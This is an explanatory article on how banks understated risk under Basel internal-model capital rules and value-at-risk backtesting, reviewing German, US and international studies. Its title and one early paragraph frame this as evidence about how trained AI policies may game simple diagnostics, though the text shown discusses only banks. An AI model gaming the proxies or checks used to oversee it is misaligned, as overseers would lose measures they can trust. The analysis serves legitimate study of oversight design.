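# How banks gamed risk-weight models and stress tests, and what this predicts for simple checks on trained AI policies

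## How do bank capital rules use a bank's own risk estimates?

Bank capital rules set the minimum amount of owners' money that banks must use to fund their loans and securities. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets international standards, which national authorities write into their own rules. Since the late 1990s, banks have been able to use their own statistical models to calculate the capital they need against trading losses. Since 2007, many large banks have also been able to use their own estimates of the risk that borrowers default. Supervisors approve the models in advance, and banks must later compare the forecasts with what happened.

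This arrangement raises a general concern that a check loses accuracy once those it examines gain from passing it. A well-known version is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people start to use it for control. Plosser and Santos apply this idea to banks in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*. The two Federal Reserve economists object that praise for bank-run models assumes the estimates are accurate, whatever consequences regulators attach to them.

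People who test AI systems face a related problem, and a few terms apply to both fields. A learned policy is a trained system that maps what it observes to decisions or actions, such as a language model that works as a software agent. A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of their real goal. A diagnostic is a check of whether a policy serves the goal or only the proxy. Gaming means improving a measured result without a matching improvement in what it stands for, whether or not anyone intends it. In banking, reported risk is the proxy and actual risk is what regulators care about. Reported risk can drift downwards through many small modelling choices, even if nobody means to deceive.

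Evidence on such a claim is usually thin, because researchers seldom know both what the examined party stood to gain and what later turned out to be true. In bank regulation, they can know both. A published formula converts each risk estimate into a capital requirement, so researchers can calculate how much a bank gains from a lower estimate, and within a year they can see whether the borrower defaulted. Several banks often lend to the same company, and each reports its own estimate. Plosser and Santos used data from a US supervisory programme on shared loans of $20 million or more; their sample holds estimates from 15 banks on loans to 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013. In Germany, supervisors approved bank models one portfolio at a time, so *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) could compare loans whose estimates set a bank's capital requirement with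 loans whose estimates did not.

### What capital is for

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners and absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors lose anything. The bank lends it out like the rest of its funding rather than holding it as idle cash. A bank with 100 euros of loans might be funded by 92 euros of deposits and 8 euros of capital. If borrowers fail to repay 5 euros, the owners bear the whole loss. If borrowers fail to repay 12 euros, the capital is gone and the depositors, a deposit insurer or taxpayers must bear the remaining 4.

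The Basel Committee's *Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) treats a bank's average yearly credit losses, called the expected loss, as an ordinary cost of lending. Banks cover this cost through the interest they charge and the provisions they set aside. Capital is meant to cover the unexpected loss, the amount by which losses in a bad year exceed the average.

Banks have reason to hold little capital. If the bank above earns 1 euro a year, its owners make 12.5 percent on their 8 euros. With 4 euros of capital and the same profit, ignoring interest on the extra deposits, they would make 25 percent. Creditors are exposed when capital is thin, but deposit insurance, central bank support and the prospect of a bailout weaken their reasons to resist. As Behn and colleagues explain, these safety nets help prevent needless bank runs but also encourage banks to take on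 more risk and debt than is good for society. A minimum capital requirement is meant to correct this. It also gives a bank that would rather hold less capital a stake in whatever number the requirement depends on.

### From fixed weights to bank models

The first international accord, Basel I, left banks almost nothing to estimate. The accord, the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), sorted assets into broad categories with five risk weights: 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent. A bank multiplied each asset's value by its risk weight and added up the results to get its risk-weighted assets. By the end of 1992, its capital had to be at least 8 percent of that total. A loan of 100 euros to a company had a weight of 100 percent and so required 8 euros of capital. A home mortgage of the same size, at 50 percent, required 4 euros, and a claim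 on a bank in one of the richer countries, at 20 percent, required 1.60 euros.

The Basel Committee acknowledged that these categories involved broad-brush judgements. Every loan in a category carried the same capital charge, so a loan to the soundest company in a country required as much capital as a loan to one close to bankruptcy. Because the riskier loan could earn far more interest, the rule made safe corporate lending relatively unattractive. The remedy was to base the charge on each asset's risk, and the banks' own staff had the most detailed information about that risk.

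Basel II, which the Committee issued in 2004, therefore offered two ways to set risk weights. Its text on minimum capital, BIS's *The First Pillar*, keeps the 8 percent minimum. Under the standardised approach, regulators fix the weights, partly using outside credit ratings. A company rated AA- or better has a weight of 20 percent, one rated between A+ and A- has 50 percent, and companies with lower ratings have 100 or 150 percent. An unrated company normally has 100 percent, as before. Under the internal ratings-based approach (IRB), a bank's own estimates of credit risk determine the weights, if its supervisor has explicitly approved this. IRB requires an expensive risk-management system, and in Germany only the largest banks adopted it.

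Basel III, the next round of reform, set minimum values for some of the inputs and results, but approved banks may still rely on their own estimates. BIS (2026) restated this in guidance published in January.

### What the bank estimates and what the supervisor fixes

IRB uses four quantities to describe each loan to a company. Its foundation and advanced versions differ in how many of the four the bank supplies.

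| Quantity | Meaning | Foundation IRB | Advanced IRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of default (PD) | The estimated chance that the borrower defaults within one year | Bank's estimate | Bank's estimate |
| Loss given default (LGD) | The share of the exposure that the bank loses if the borrower defaults | Supervisory value | Bank's estimate |
| Exposure at default (EAD) | The amount outstanding at default, including likely further drawings on a credit line | Supervisory rules | Bank's estimate |
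| Effective maturity (M) | The remaining life of the loan, in years | Generally 2.5 years in Basel II | Bank's calculation |

Basel II set the supervisory LGD at 45 percent for an ordinary unsecured loan to a company and at 75 percent for a subordinated loan, which the borrower repays only after its other debts. The current chapter on risk components in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* lowers the ordinary figure to 40 percent for non-financial companies and raises the lowest PD that a bank may enter for a company from 0.03 to 0.05 percent. The overview chapter of the *IRB approach* provides no foundation version for loans to households and very small firms, so the bank must estimate PD, LGD and EAD itself. That chapter also withdraws the advanced version for loans to banks and to companies in groups with revenues above 500 million euros.

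Neither version lets the bank choose the formula. Banks supply the inputs, and the Committee's own function converts them into capital.

### The corporate risk-weight formula

For a loan to a large company that is not in default, Basel II gives the following calculation (the terms here are slightly rearranged):

```
w   = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))
R   = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w)
b   = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

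K   = LGD × [ N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD ]
          × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

Risk-weighted assets = 12.5 × K × EAD
```

K is the capital requirement as a share of the exposure. PD and LGD are decimals, so 1 percent is 0.01. N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability, and G is its inverse.

The formula builds on the economist Robert Merton's idea that a company defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes. The value of those assets changes partly with the economy as a whole and partly for reasons specific to the company. In a very large portfolio of small loans, the company-specific changes cancel out, so only the state of the economy can make total losses much higher than average. The formula calculates how many borrowers of a given quality would default in a downturn so severe that only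 one year in a thousand is worse.

G(PD) is the point at which the borrower defaults, measured in standard deviations. G(0.999), about 3.09, is the severity of the downturn. R, the asset correlation, measures how strongly the borrower's assets are linked to the economy. It falls from 24 percent for the safest borrowers towards 12 percent for the riskiest, because supervisors' data suggested that weak companies more often fail for reasons unrelated to the economy. Applying N( ) to the whole expression inside it gives the borrower's probability of default in the severe downturn, which is higher than PD.

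Subtracting the ordinary PD and multiplying by LGD gives the unexpected loss. The final factor adjusts for maturity. It equals 1 for a one-year loan and rises with the length of the loan. It rises faster for safe borrowers because they have more room to deteriorate before they default. Multiplying by 12.5, which is 1 divided by 8 percent, converts the capital requirement into risk-weighted assets, so that 8 percent of those assets equals the capital requirement.

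The example below uses a loan of 100 euros with an LGD of 45 percent and a maturity of 2.5 years. The steps follow from the formula, and the final risk weights match those in *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), a reprint of a Basel II annex.

| Step | PD of 0.1% | PD of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Asset correlation | 23.4% | 19.3% |
| Probability of default in the severe downturn | 3.4% | 14.0% |
| Loss in the severe downturn | €1.54 | €6.31 |
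| Less expected loss | €0.05 | €0.45 |
| Unexpected loss | €1.49 | €5.86 |
| Maturity factor | 1.59 | 1.26 |
| Capital requirement | €2.37 | €7.39 |
| Risk weight | 29.65% | 92.32% |

The standardised approach would require 8 euros of capital for either loan if the company had no rating. IRB therefore lowers the requirement by 5.63 euros for the safer loan and by only 61 cents for the riskier one. The Committee intended this difference, as long as the PD is right.

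The formula sets the capital for each loan without regard to the rest of the portfolio. The Basel Committee imposed this condition to keep the system workable for many banks and countries, and it means that a lower PD estimate for any one borrower immediately reduces the total requirement. The Committee said it chose the one-in-a-thousand standard partly to protect against errors in the banks' estimates. Such a margin works well against errors in both directions, which tend to offset each other across thousands of loans, but errors that are mostly in the same direction add up.

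### Where a lower estimate saves the most

The curve that links PD to capital is steepest at the low end. For a loan to a very safe company, lowering the PD from 0.10 to 0.05 percent reduces the risk weight from 29.65 to 19.65 percent. This frees 80 cents of capital per 100 euros lent, or 80 million euros on 10 billion euros of such loans. Freeing about as much capital takes a larger cut when the PD is higher. The bank would have to lower its estimate from 1 to 0.75 percent to free 76 cents per 100 euros, or from 5 to 4 percent to free 82 cents.

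Which borrowers offer the largest capital saving depends on how the cut in the probability of default (PD) is measured. On a 100-euro loan, halving a PD of 1 percent frees 1.82 euros of capital, compared with 80 cents from halving a PD of 0.1 percent, because the riskier loan requires more capital to begin with. As a share of the capital requirement, halving the lower PD saves more, 34 percent against 25 percent. Understating the PD by a given number of percentage points saves by far the most capital on the safest borrowers.

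A bank on the advanced approach can also lower its capital requirement by lowering its estimate of loss given default (LGD). The requirement is proportional to LGD, so halving the estimate halves the requirement, whatever the probability of default.

### Approval and annual validation

A bank must show its supervisor that its rating system meets a long list of conditions, both before it starts using its own risk estimates and for as long as it uses them. These conditions are in the chapter on minimum requirements in the Basel Committee's *IRB approach*. For loans to companies, the system must have at least seven grades for borrowers that are not in default, each with its own PD and written criteria clear enough for an outsider to reproduce the rating. The bank must use all relevant information, and the less it has, the more cautious the rating must be.

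After its model is approved, the bank must validate it at least once a year by comparing the default rate in each grade with the PD it estimated and showing that the difference is within the expected range. If defaults keep exceeding the estimates, the bank must raise the estimates. BIS disclosure templates include one for this comparison, so part of the record is public.

The annual comparison of forecast and actual defaults is weakest for very safe borrowers, where a small understatement of PD saves the most capital. Suppose 1,000 companies have a true PD of 0.1 percent and the bank reports 0.05 percent. On average, one company will default each year, while the bank's estimate implies 0.5. If defaults were independent, nearly three years in four would have one default or none, and neither result is good evidence against the bank's estimate. Longer histories help, which is why the rules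 call for data covering one or more complete business cycles. But defaults cluster in recessions, so a run of calm years can make a low estimate look sound.

The Basel Committee knew that banks would be tempted to lower their capital requirements. Its rules forbid them to move borrowers between rating systems for that purpose, and say that a plan to adopt IRB must not be "motivated by a desire to adopt an approach that minimises its capital charge". Supervisors cannot easily check a bank's motive, but they can examine its extensive documentation and statistics. According to Behn and colleagues, many banks run more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, all of which need constant recalibration by the bank and attention from the supervisor.

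### Trading losses and hypothetical crises

For the securities and derivatives that banks trade, regulators adopted a different model-based measure called value-at-risk (VaR). It is the trading loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small, stated share of days, such as 1 percent. A bank that reports a daily VaR of 10 million euros at that level should lose more than 10 million on about one trading day in a hundred.

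Trading produces a new result every day, so a value-at-risk forecast is much easier to check than a probability of default (PD). A backtest compares the reported value-at-risk with actual gains and losses, and each day when the loss exceeds the reported figure is a backtest exception. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), supervisors count the exceptions over the latest 250 or so trading days. An accurate model should produce two or three, and too many can lead to a higher capital requirement. The Committee chose a plain count for its simplicity and conceded that any threshold strict enough to catch every bad model would also flag many good ones.

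A stress test projects a bank's losses and capital under a hypothetical crisis, such as a deep recession with a fall in house prices. Basel II required IRB banks to run such tests on their own loans and to make sure they would still have enough capital. Supervisors also run stress tests across many banks at once. Unlike a backtest, a stress test usually has no actual outcome to compare with the projection, since the crisis may never happen.

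## Did banks report lower risk once their estimates set their capital?

Large German banks reported a lower probability of default (PD) for a company when the estimate set their capital requirement than when it did not. The companies then defaulted more often than the estimates implied. Behn and colleagues showed this in a 2022 *Journal of Finance* study using the German credit register, in which the central bank records loans of at least 1.5 million euros. Since 2008, banks have also had to report each borrower's PD, the loan's risk weight and collateral, any loss on it, and whether IRB or the standardised approach sets its capital requirement. The study uses year-end data from 2008 to 2012, which span both a recession and a recovery.

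Of the 1,603 banks in the data, 45 adopted IRB, but they made about half of the loans. The comparison of PDs uses only these 45 banks.

### A switch in stages

A German bank had to move its loans to IRB in stages. It gave the supervisor a plan that divided its loans into portfolios, such as loans to medium-sized firms or to one industry, and set a date for moving each, at most five years ahead. Before the supervisor approved a portfolio's model, the bank had to show that it had already used the model internally for at least three years. Supervisors took applications roughly in order of arrival. They lacked the staff to examine every model at once, and they held back models with too little data. After approval, every loan in the portfolio moved permanently, so the bank could not choose to move only the loans that suited it.

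For several years, therefore, the same bank had some loans for which a lower PD estimate reduced the capital requirement and others still waiting for approval to use the bank's estimates. The bank also reported PDs for the waiting loans, because it needed a record to win approval, but the standardised approach set their capital requirement, so a lower PD did not reduce it.

Suppose a company borrows from two banks, and its loan is in a portfolio that has moved to IRB at the first bank but not yet at the second. Both banks' PDs refer to the same event, because German loan contracts usually contain cross-default clauses, under which a default on one loan counts as a default on all. Differences in collateral don't matter here because collateral affects how much a bank loses after a default, which is calculated separately. If the first bank reports a PD of 0.3 percent and the second reports 0.4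 percent, the state of the company or the economy cannot explain the difference.

The first bank might simply be more optimistic about everyone. Behn and colleagues therefore also compared each bank with itself, using this regression (in words):

```
log(PD) = firm-and-year effect + bank-and-year effect
          + δ × IRB + loan characteristics + error
```

IRB equals 1 if the bank produced the estimate under IRB and 0 if the loan was still waiting to move to IRB. The firm-and-year effect removes everything about a firm in a given year that is common to all its lenders. The bank-and-year effect removes a bank's general optimism or caution in that year. δ is the average remaining difference associated with the capital rule. The researchers estimated it from 50,798 yearly observations of firms that had at least one loan of each kind.

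Banks did not assign portfolios to IRB at random, so the two groups of models could differ in quality. They started with the portfolios for which they had the most data and the best models. That should have made the IRB estimates more accurate, so the order in which banks switched portfolios is a less likely explanation for a larger error on IRB loans.

A second doubt is that banks might have reported overcautious PDs on the waiting loans, which served as the benchmark, to please the supervisor. In a 2015 draft, Behn and colleagues replied that a model had to predict defaults without bias in either direction to be approved, so too much caution would only have delayed the capital saving. Supervisors they spoke to had seen no sign of such overcaution. This is only partly reassuring, because PDs on waiting loans did turn out somewhat too high. Comparing IRB estimates with actual defaults does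 not require the waiting loans as a benchmark.

### Lower estimates without fewer defaults

The table gives average PDs and the share of loans that defaulted within the following four quarters.

| Year | PD, IRB loans | Default rate, IRB loans | PD, waiting loans | Default rate, waiting loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 1.53% | 3.05% | 2.65% | 2.57% |
| 2009 | 1.93% | 2.89% | 2.92% | 2.48% |
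| 2010 | 1.99% | 2.30% | 2.64% | 1.73% |
| 2011 | 1.74% | 2.51% | 2.39% | 1.88% |
| 2012 | 1.60% | 2.13% | 2.37% | 1.93% |

Banks build PD models from past data, so their estimates should be too low as a recession begins and too high in the recovery. For waiting loans, the estimates were close in 2008 and too high afterwards. For IRB loans, they were too low in all five years, including the recovery. Banks also reported IRB loans as safer than waiting loans, although the IRB loans defaulted more often.

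The difference in PDs does not come from different borrowers, since PDs under IRB were 29 percent lower than PDs on waiting loans to the same firm in the same year. Allowing for each bank's general optimism reduces the difference to 22 percent. For a borrower with the median PD of 0.38 percent, a bank needed 5.19 euros of capital per 100 euros of unsecured lending. If that PD was 22 to 29 percent too low, the bank should have had between 5.85 and 6.09 euros.

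Risk weights, which unlike PDs take account of collateral, show a similar pattern. Regulators had deliberately set capital requirements slightly lower under IRB than under the standardised approach, so Behn and colleagues compared the actual risk weights on IRB loans with those the IRB formula would have given the waiting loans. The actual risk weights were still 5 to 7 percentage points lower for the same firm in the same year.

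Losses were similar or higher on the IRB loans. In the same-firm comparison, loss rates were about 0.1 percentage points higher, and in the strictest version the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The loss data are weaker than the default data because the register records only the first write-off after a default, and that figure is missing for about a third of defaulted loans. In totals for whole portfolios, which include banks' later corrections, losses were 0.64 to 0.78 percentage points higher under IRB, but this comparison does not hold the borrower constant.

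Banks also charged more interest on IRB loans, by 1 to 2 percentage points for the same firm in the same year. The register does not record interest rates, so the researchers inferred them from repayment patterns and the borrowers' accounts, and the estimate rests on only 1,677 observations. If interest rates reflect risk, banks priced IRB loans as riskier even though they reported them as safer. The extra interest could help cover losses, but only if banks kept it, and IRB banks paid out 40 percent of their profits to shareholders in these years.

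Lower capital requirements also affected who received credit. Around the introduction of Basel II, banks that chose IRB increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to banks that stayed with the standardised approach. Within the IRB banks, loans in portfolios that had moved to IRB grew about 8 percent more than loans in portfolios still waiting to move. The extra lending went mainly to firms with low PDs, as regulators had hoped, but those firms' reported PDs were also proportionally the furthest from their actual default rates.

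### The largest shortfall was on the safest loans

Behn and colleagues expected banks to underreport PDs most for safe borrowers, because the curve that links PD to capital is steepest there. They sorted the 237,985 yearly observations of IRB loans by reported PD into four groups of equal size. For each group, they calculated how much capital the formula would require if it used the actual default rate instead of the reported PD.

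| Reported PD | Default rate as a multiple of reported PD | Capital per €100 at reported PD | Capital per €100 at actual default rate | Unsecured lending, € billion | Extra capital needed, € billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.12% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 | 580 | 24.4 |
| 0.12–0.39% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 | 147 | 5.7 |
| 0.39–1.14% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 | 121 | 3.4 |
| Above 1.14% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 | 156 | 1.2 |
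| All | | | | 1,003 | 34.7 |

In the safest group, banks reported an average default probability of 0.06 percent, but 0.53 percent of the loans defaulted. The reported figure matches the default record of bonds that Moody's rates Aa3, which is high quality. The actual figure matches the record of bonds rated Ba1, seven steps lower and just below investment grade. In the riskiest group, the estimates were close to the actual default rate.

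The total shortfall of 34.7 billion euros equals 76 percent of the 45.6 billion that the formula required at the reported PDs. About 70 percent of it comes from the safest group, which had the largest proportional error, was on the steepest part of the curve, and had the most unsecured lending. The researchers call the figure a back-of-the-envelope calculation. It treats the default rates of 2008 to 2012 as the correct PDs, although Basel rules ask for a long-run average and these years began with a severe recession. Waiting loans went through the same years without a shortfall, so the recession alone doesn't explain the low IRB estimates well, but it could still have inflated the euro amount.

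Sorting loans by their reported probability of default also exaggerates the pattern. The lowest group will collect many of the estimates that are too low by chance, so defaults there would somewhat exceed the estimates even if the models were right on average. But the highest group would collect many estimates that are too high by chance, and defaults there still exceeded the estimates.

A more robust version of the test sorts firms by the average PD that all their IRB-bank lenders initially reported, so that one bank's error matters less. PDs on IRB loans were about 30 percent lower than PDs on waiting loans to the same firm among firms below the median, and about 12 percent lower among firms above it. The pattern is therefore real, though probably less steep than in the table.

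Whether banks understated risk most for their safest borrowers also depends on the unit. The default rate exceeded the average PD by 0.83 percentage points across all IRB loans, but by only 0.47 points in the safest group. In proportion, however, banks understated risk most for the safest group, and doing so saved them the most capital per euro lent.

### Banks with less capital reported lower risk

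A bank close to its minimum gains more from a lower requirement than a bank with capital to spare. Behn and colleagues sorted the IRB loans into four groups by the lender's capital ratio (capital divided by risk-weighted assets). Reported PDs understated actual default rates most at banks with ratios up to 9.9 percent, and less in the middle groups. At banks with ratios above 16.7 percent, reported PDs were higher than actual default rates.

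The result also holds for shared borrowers. Among IRB banks that lent to the same firm in the same year, a bank whose capital ratio was one percentage point higher reported a PD about 2 percent higher. Low PDs raise a bank's capital ratio by reducing its risk-weighted assets. This effect would link higher capital ratios to lower PDs, so it cannot have produced the finding and may have hidden part of it.

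The researchers also found that banks that depended most on lending for their income reported lower PDs than banks with more income from fees and trading. The capital charge on loans matters most for these lending-dependent banks. Larger IRB banks, however, reported slightly higher PDs for the same firm, perhaps because they had other ways to reduce their capital requirements.

### The models ranked borrowers well

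A default model should rank borrowers correctly from safest to riskiest, which statisticians call discrimination, and get the level of risk right, which they call calibration. Behn and colleagues tested discrimination separately and found that IRB models were slightly better than the models for waiting portfolios at distinguishing borrowers who later defaulted from those who did not.

A model can rank borrowers better and still set their PDs much too low. If a bank multiplied every PD by 0.7, the order of its borrowers would not change, and neither would any statistic that depends only on that order, but the capital requirement for every loan would fall. A supervisor who judged the German models by their ranking alone would have preferred the ones that understated risk.

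Supervisors also check levels, but they examine one model at a time. Each model covers a small part of one bank's loans and so has few defaults to check against, while the researchers could pool defaults from 45 banks over five years. Supervisors also had little sudden change to notice, because the underestimation came mainly from newly issued loans. Banks did not significantly lower the PDs of existing borrowers when those PDs began to set a portfolio's capital requirement.

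An outside opinion on the borrower may limit underreporting by giving the supervisor something to compare with the bank's estimate. Banks underreported risk less for firms with a credit rating from an agency, but only 0.1 percent of the firms had one, so this result is tentative.

### The same loan in the books of several American banks

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, studied US syndicated loans, in which several banks lend to the same borrower under the same contract. This allows an almost direct comparison between banks, but the study has no control group of loans whose risk estimates don't affect capital requirements. They conclude that banks with less capital report lower risk, especially on large, risky and opaque loans.

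In their 2014 staff report, Plosser and Santos took the median of the PDs that banks reported for each loan in each quarter and measured how far each bank was from it. One bank's estimates averaged 25 percent below the median, and another's averaged 69 percent above. For most loans, only a few banks reported. When there are just two, the median lies halfway between them, so each bank's distance from it is only half the gap between the banks.

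These differences were related to banks' Tier 1 capital ratios, which count only the highest-quality capital. A ratio one percentage point lower was associated with PDs 0.07 percentage points lower relative to the median. Across whole loan portfolios, the difference in PDs between banks with little capital and banks with a lot was as large as 1 percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted assets of a typical loan by about a third. Estimates of loss given default (LGD) were not related to capital in this way.

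A bank that likes risk might hold little capital and take an optimistic view of its borrowers without trying to influence its capital requirement. Plosser and Santos therefore compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting attitude to risk. Banks still reported lower PDs when they had less capital. The relation was stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less, than for companies with publicly traded shares. This agrees with the tentative German result on rated firms.

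The American study has no data on defaults, so it shows that some banks were more optimistic than others about the same borrower, but not which banks were right. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period, reporting IRB estimates while the older rules set their capital. Those banks had reason to settle on favourable models before the switch, but their estimates did not yet reduce the capital they had to hold.

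The American result is less favourable than the German one on how informative the models' estimates were. Plosser and Santos examined how well a bank's reported PDs explained the interest rates it charged, using the eight banks with enough new loans. PDs explained less of the variation in rates at banks with little capital. Those banks seem to have set rates using information about borrowers that their reported PDs left out. Lower estimates may therefore also be less informative, even though the German IRB models ranked borrowers slightly better than the models researchers compared them with.

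The two studies' results also appear to differ on which loans had the most underreporting. In Germany it was greatest on the safest loans, while in the United States the link between underreporting and bank capital was strongest on risky ones. Part of the difference comes from measurement. The German result is clearest in proportional terms, but Plosser and Santos measured the link in percentage points, which leaves almost no room for a large gap when a borrower's PD is 0.05 percent.

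The two teams also reason differently from the same curve. Behn and colleagues expected more underreporting where the curve is steep, because each small cut in the estimate saves more capital there. Plosser and Santos expected larger cuts where it is flat, because a bank needs a larger cut there to save a given amount. If the same incentive can predict either pattern, finding more underreporting on one kind of loan is weak evidence about motives. The link between low capital and low estimates is stronger evidence, because both teams predicted and found it.

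### Approval in 21 countries

A third design follows banks before and after they won approval for IRB. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2014), in *The manipulation of basel risk-weights*, used 115 banks from 21 OECD countries. They had no data on individual loans, so they used balance sheets to calculate each bank's risk-weight density, which is its risk-weighted assets divided by its total assets. This gives the average risk weight on everything the bank owns.

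In the 2013 working paper of the same title, Mariathasan and Merrouche covered 2004 to 2010 and found that density fell by 0.029 after approval, from an average of 0.515 to 0.486. This raised the average bank's capital ratio from 10.57 to 11.21 percent without any new capital. The estimate allows for the bank's size, its total lending, economic growth, and events that affected all banks in a given year.

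Such a fall could occur without underreporting, because IRB was supposed to give safe assets lower risk weights and encouraged banks to buy more of them. When the researchers controlled for the mix of corporate loans, home loans and liquid assets, the average fall was no longer statistically significant. However, few banks reported this detail, which left only 148 yearly observations. The fall persisted among weakly capitalised banks.

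The fall in reported risk was smaller in countries with stronger rules on external audits, and larger where one supervisor had to oversee many IRB banks.

Among banks that failed or needed a rescue between 2007 and 2010, average risk weights rose beforehand at those that had not adopted IRB, as they should when a bank's assets become riskier. They did not rise at the banks that had adopted IRB, and at the weakly capitalised ones they fell, so those banks' reported figures improved as they approached failure.

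This study also finds a link between weak capital and low reported risk, but in a much wider group of banking systems than just Germany and the United States. Its evidence is less precise, because a balance sheet cannot show whether a bank changed its estimates or its assets.

The German and international results differ on whether more discretion leads to lower reported risk. In Germany, loans under advanced IRB, where the bank supplies more of the inputs, tended to have lower risk weights and higher losses than loans under foundation IRB. The difference was not statistically reliable in the strictest comparison. Internationally, Mariathasan and Merrouche found no additional fall in risk weights at banks approved for the advanced version, but most of those banks used it for only a small share of their assets, so this result does not settle the question.

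### Most disagreement between banks looks random

Berg and Koziol (2017), in *An analysis of the consistency of banks' internal ratings*, reached a milder conclusion from German credit register data for the same years. They compared the PDs that 40 banks reported for 17,000 corporate borrowers. Banks often disagreed widely about the same borrower, but consistent differences between banks explained only 5 percent of the variation. The rest was idiosyncratic, so a bank might be more optimistic than its competitors about one firm and more pessimistic about the next.

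The researchers then replaced each bank's own risk weights with the average across all banks. For the ten largest banks, this raised or lowered the reported capital ratio by at most 10 percent, or roughly 1 percentage point.

Consistent differences make up a small share of the variance, but they can still matter a great deal for capital because only the idiosyncratic errors cancel out across a portfolio. If a bank has 1,000 loans of equal size, its errors on individual borrowers are independent, and its general tendency accounts for 5% of the variance and idiosyncratic errors for 95%, the general tendency typically shifts its average PD about seven times as much as the idiosyncratic errors do.

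The split may depend on the type of loan. *Consistency of Banks' Internal Probability of Default Estimates* (Stepankova, 2020) concluded that a considerable part of the variance is systematic, especially in models for lending to funds.

Berg and Koziol found modest effects where Behn and colleagues found large ones, mainly because the two studies used different benchmarks. Berg and Koziol compared each bank with the average across banks, which shows which banks are more optimistic than the rest. If every bank reports PDs that are 30 percent too low, the average is also 30 percent too low, and every bank looks accurate. Only a comparison with defaults, which Behn and colleagues used, can reveal an error that the banks share. A capital ratio within 10 percent of the average is therefore compatible with a 76 percent shortfall in the capital required for the loans.

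## Did backtesting keep trading-risk models accurate?

Under backtesting, banks' risk figures were cautious in calm markets but far too low in the financial crisis. From 2002 to 2006, large banks' losses exceeded their reported value-at-risk (VaR) much less often than they would have if the models were accurate. From 2007 to 2009, losses exceeded VaR more than twice as often as they would have with accurate models, and this excess frequency was greatest when a bank's capital had fallen.

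The backtest is the closest thing in bank regulation to a simple check that anyone can audit, because a supervisor can count exceptions without understanding the bank's model.

### The count and the penalty

A bank that uses its own model for trading risk multiplies its average VaR over the last 60 trading days by at least 3 to get the main part of its capital requirement. With an average VaR of 100 million euros, it needs at least 300 million euros of capital. This VaR covers losses over ten days at the 99 percent level. The backtest uses a one-day VaR, because a large bank's positions change so much in ten days that comparing a ten-day VaR with actual results would mean little.

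The bank updates its count of backtest exceptions every quarter. The Basel Committee set the following multipliers in 1996. The last column gives the chance that an accurate model produces each result.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Chance with an accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 6.7% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 2.7% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.0% |
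| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.3% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | Less than 0.1% |

In the yellow zone, the supervisor normally raises the multiplier unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is meant to be automatic, and the bank must start improving the model immediately. If the model has severe problems, the supervisor can forbid the bank from using it to calculate capital requirements.

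The Committee chose three zones because no single cut-off separates good models from bad ones. A cut-off at five exceptions wrongly flags 10.8 percent of accurate models. It also passes 43.9 percent of models whose VaR covers losses on only 98 percent of days, and 12.8 percent of models that cover 97 percent. A cut-off at seven would wrongly flag only 1.4 percent of accurate models, but it would pass 37.5 percent of those that cover 97 percent. This matters for capital because, if trading results follow a normal distribution, a VaR that covers 99 percent of days is nearly 25 percent higher than one that covers 97 percent.

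### What a bank saves by reporting too little

Suppose a bank's daily trading results are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 million euros. Its accurate one-day VaR is 2.33 standard deviations, or 23.3 million euros, and losses exceed this on 1 percent of days. If the bank reports 12 percent less, 20.5 million euros, losses exceed the reported figure on 2.03 percent of days. The table applies the 1996 multipliers to this bank, assuming that exceptions on different days are independent.

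| Reported VaR | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Chance of five or more | Average multiplier | Average charge as a multiple of true VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 2.5 | 10.8% | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| 5% too low | 3.4 | 25% | 3.13 | 2.97 |
| 12% too low | 5.1 | 57.5% | 3.33 | 2.93 |
| 25% too low | 10.1 | 97.5% | 3.85 | 2.89 |
| 50% too low | 30.6 | Almost 100% | 4.00 | 2.00 |

A bank that reports a VaR 12 percent below the true figure will probably incur a penalty, but its average charge is still about 4 percent lower than if it had reported accurately. Reporting 10 percent too much raises the average charge to about 3.30 times the true VaR, an increase that outweighs the savings from fewer penalties.

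The penalty is too small to deter underreporting because the Committee designed it only to make up the missing capital. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98 percent coverage. With normal returns, a VaR at that level must rise by about 14 percent to meet the 99 percent standard, so the Committee raised the multiplier of 3 by roughly that proportion, adding 0.40. An underreporting bank would gain nothing if it always received this increase, but a bank with 98 percent coverage avoids it more than 40 percent of the time. The multiplier also stops rising at 4, so once a bank is sure to reach ten exceptions, any further cut in its reported VaR reduces its capital charge.

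Most importantly, this calculation leaves out the supervisor's power to withdraw the model. The bank would then have to use the standardised approach, which can require much more capital, and this threat is the only strong deterrent to halving the reported figure. The calculation also leaves out the effort of explaining exceptions to the supervisor.

The table omits two other factors that make underreporting more attractive. First, the bank saves capital immediately, while the penalty comes months later, when new capital may be easier to raise. Second, large losses are more common in real markets than in a normal distribution. Under a standard fatter-tailed distribution (Student's t with four degrees of freedom), a figure 12 percent too low produces exceptions on 1.5 percent of days, compared with 2.03 percent under a normal distribution, so the bank is less likely to incur a penalty.

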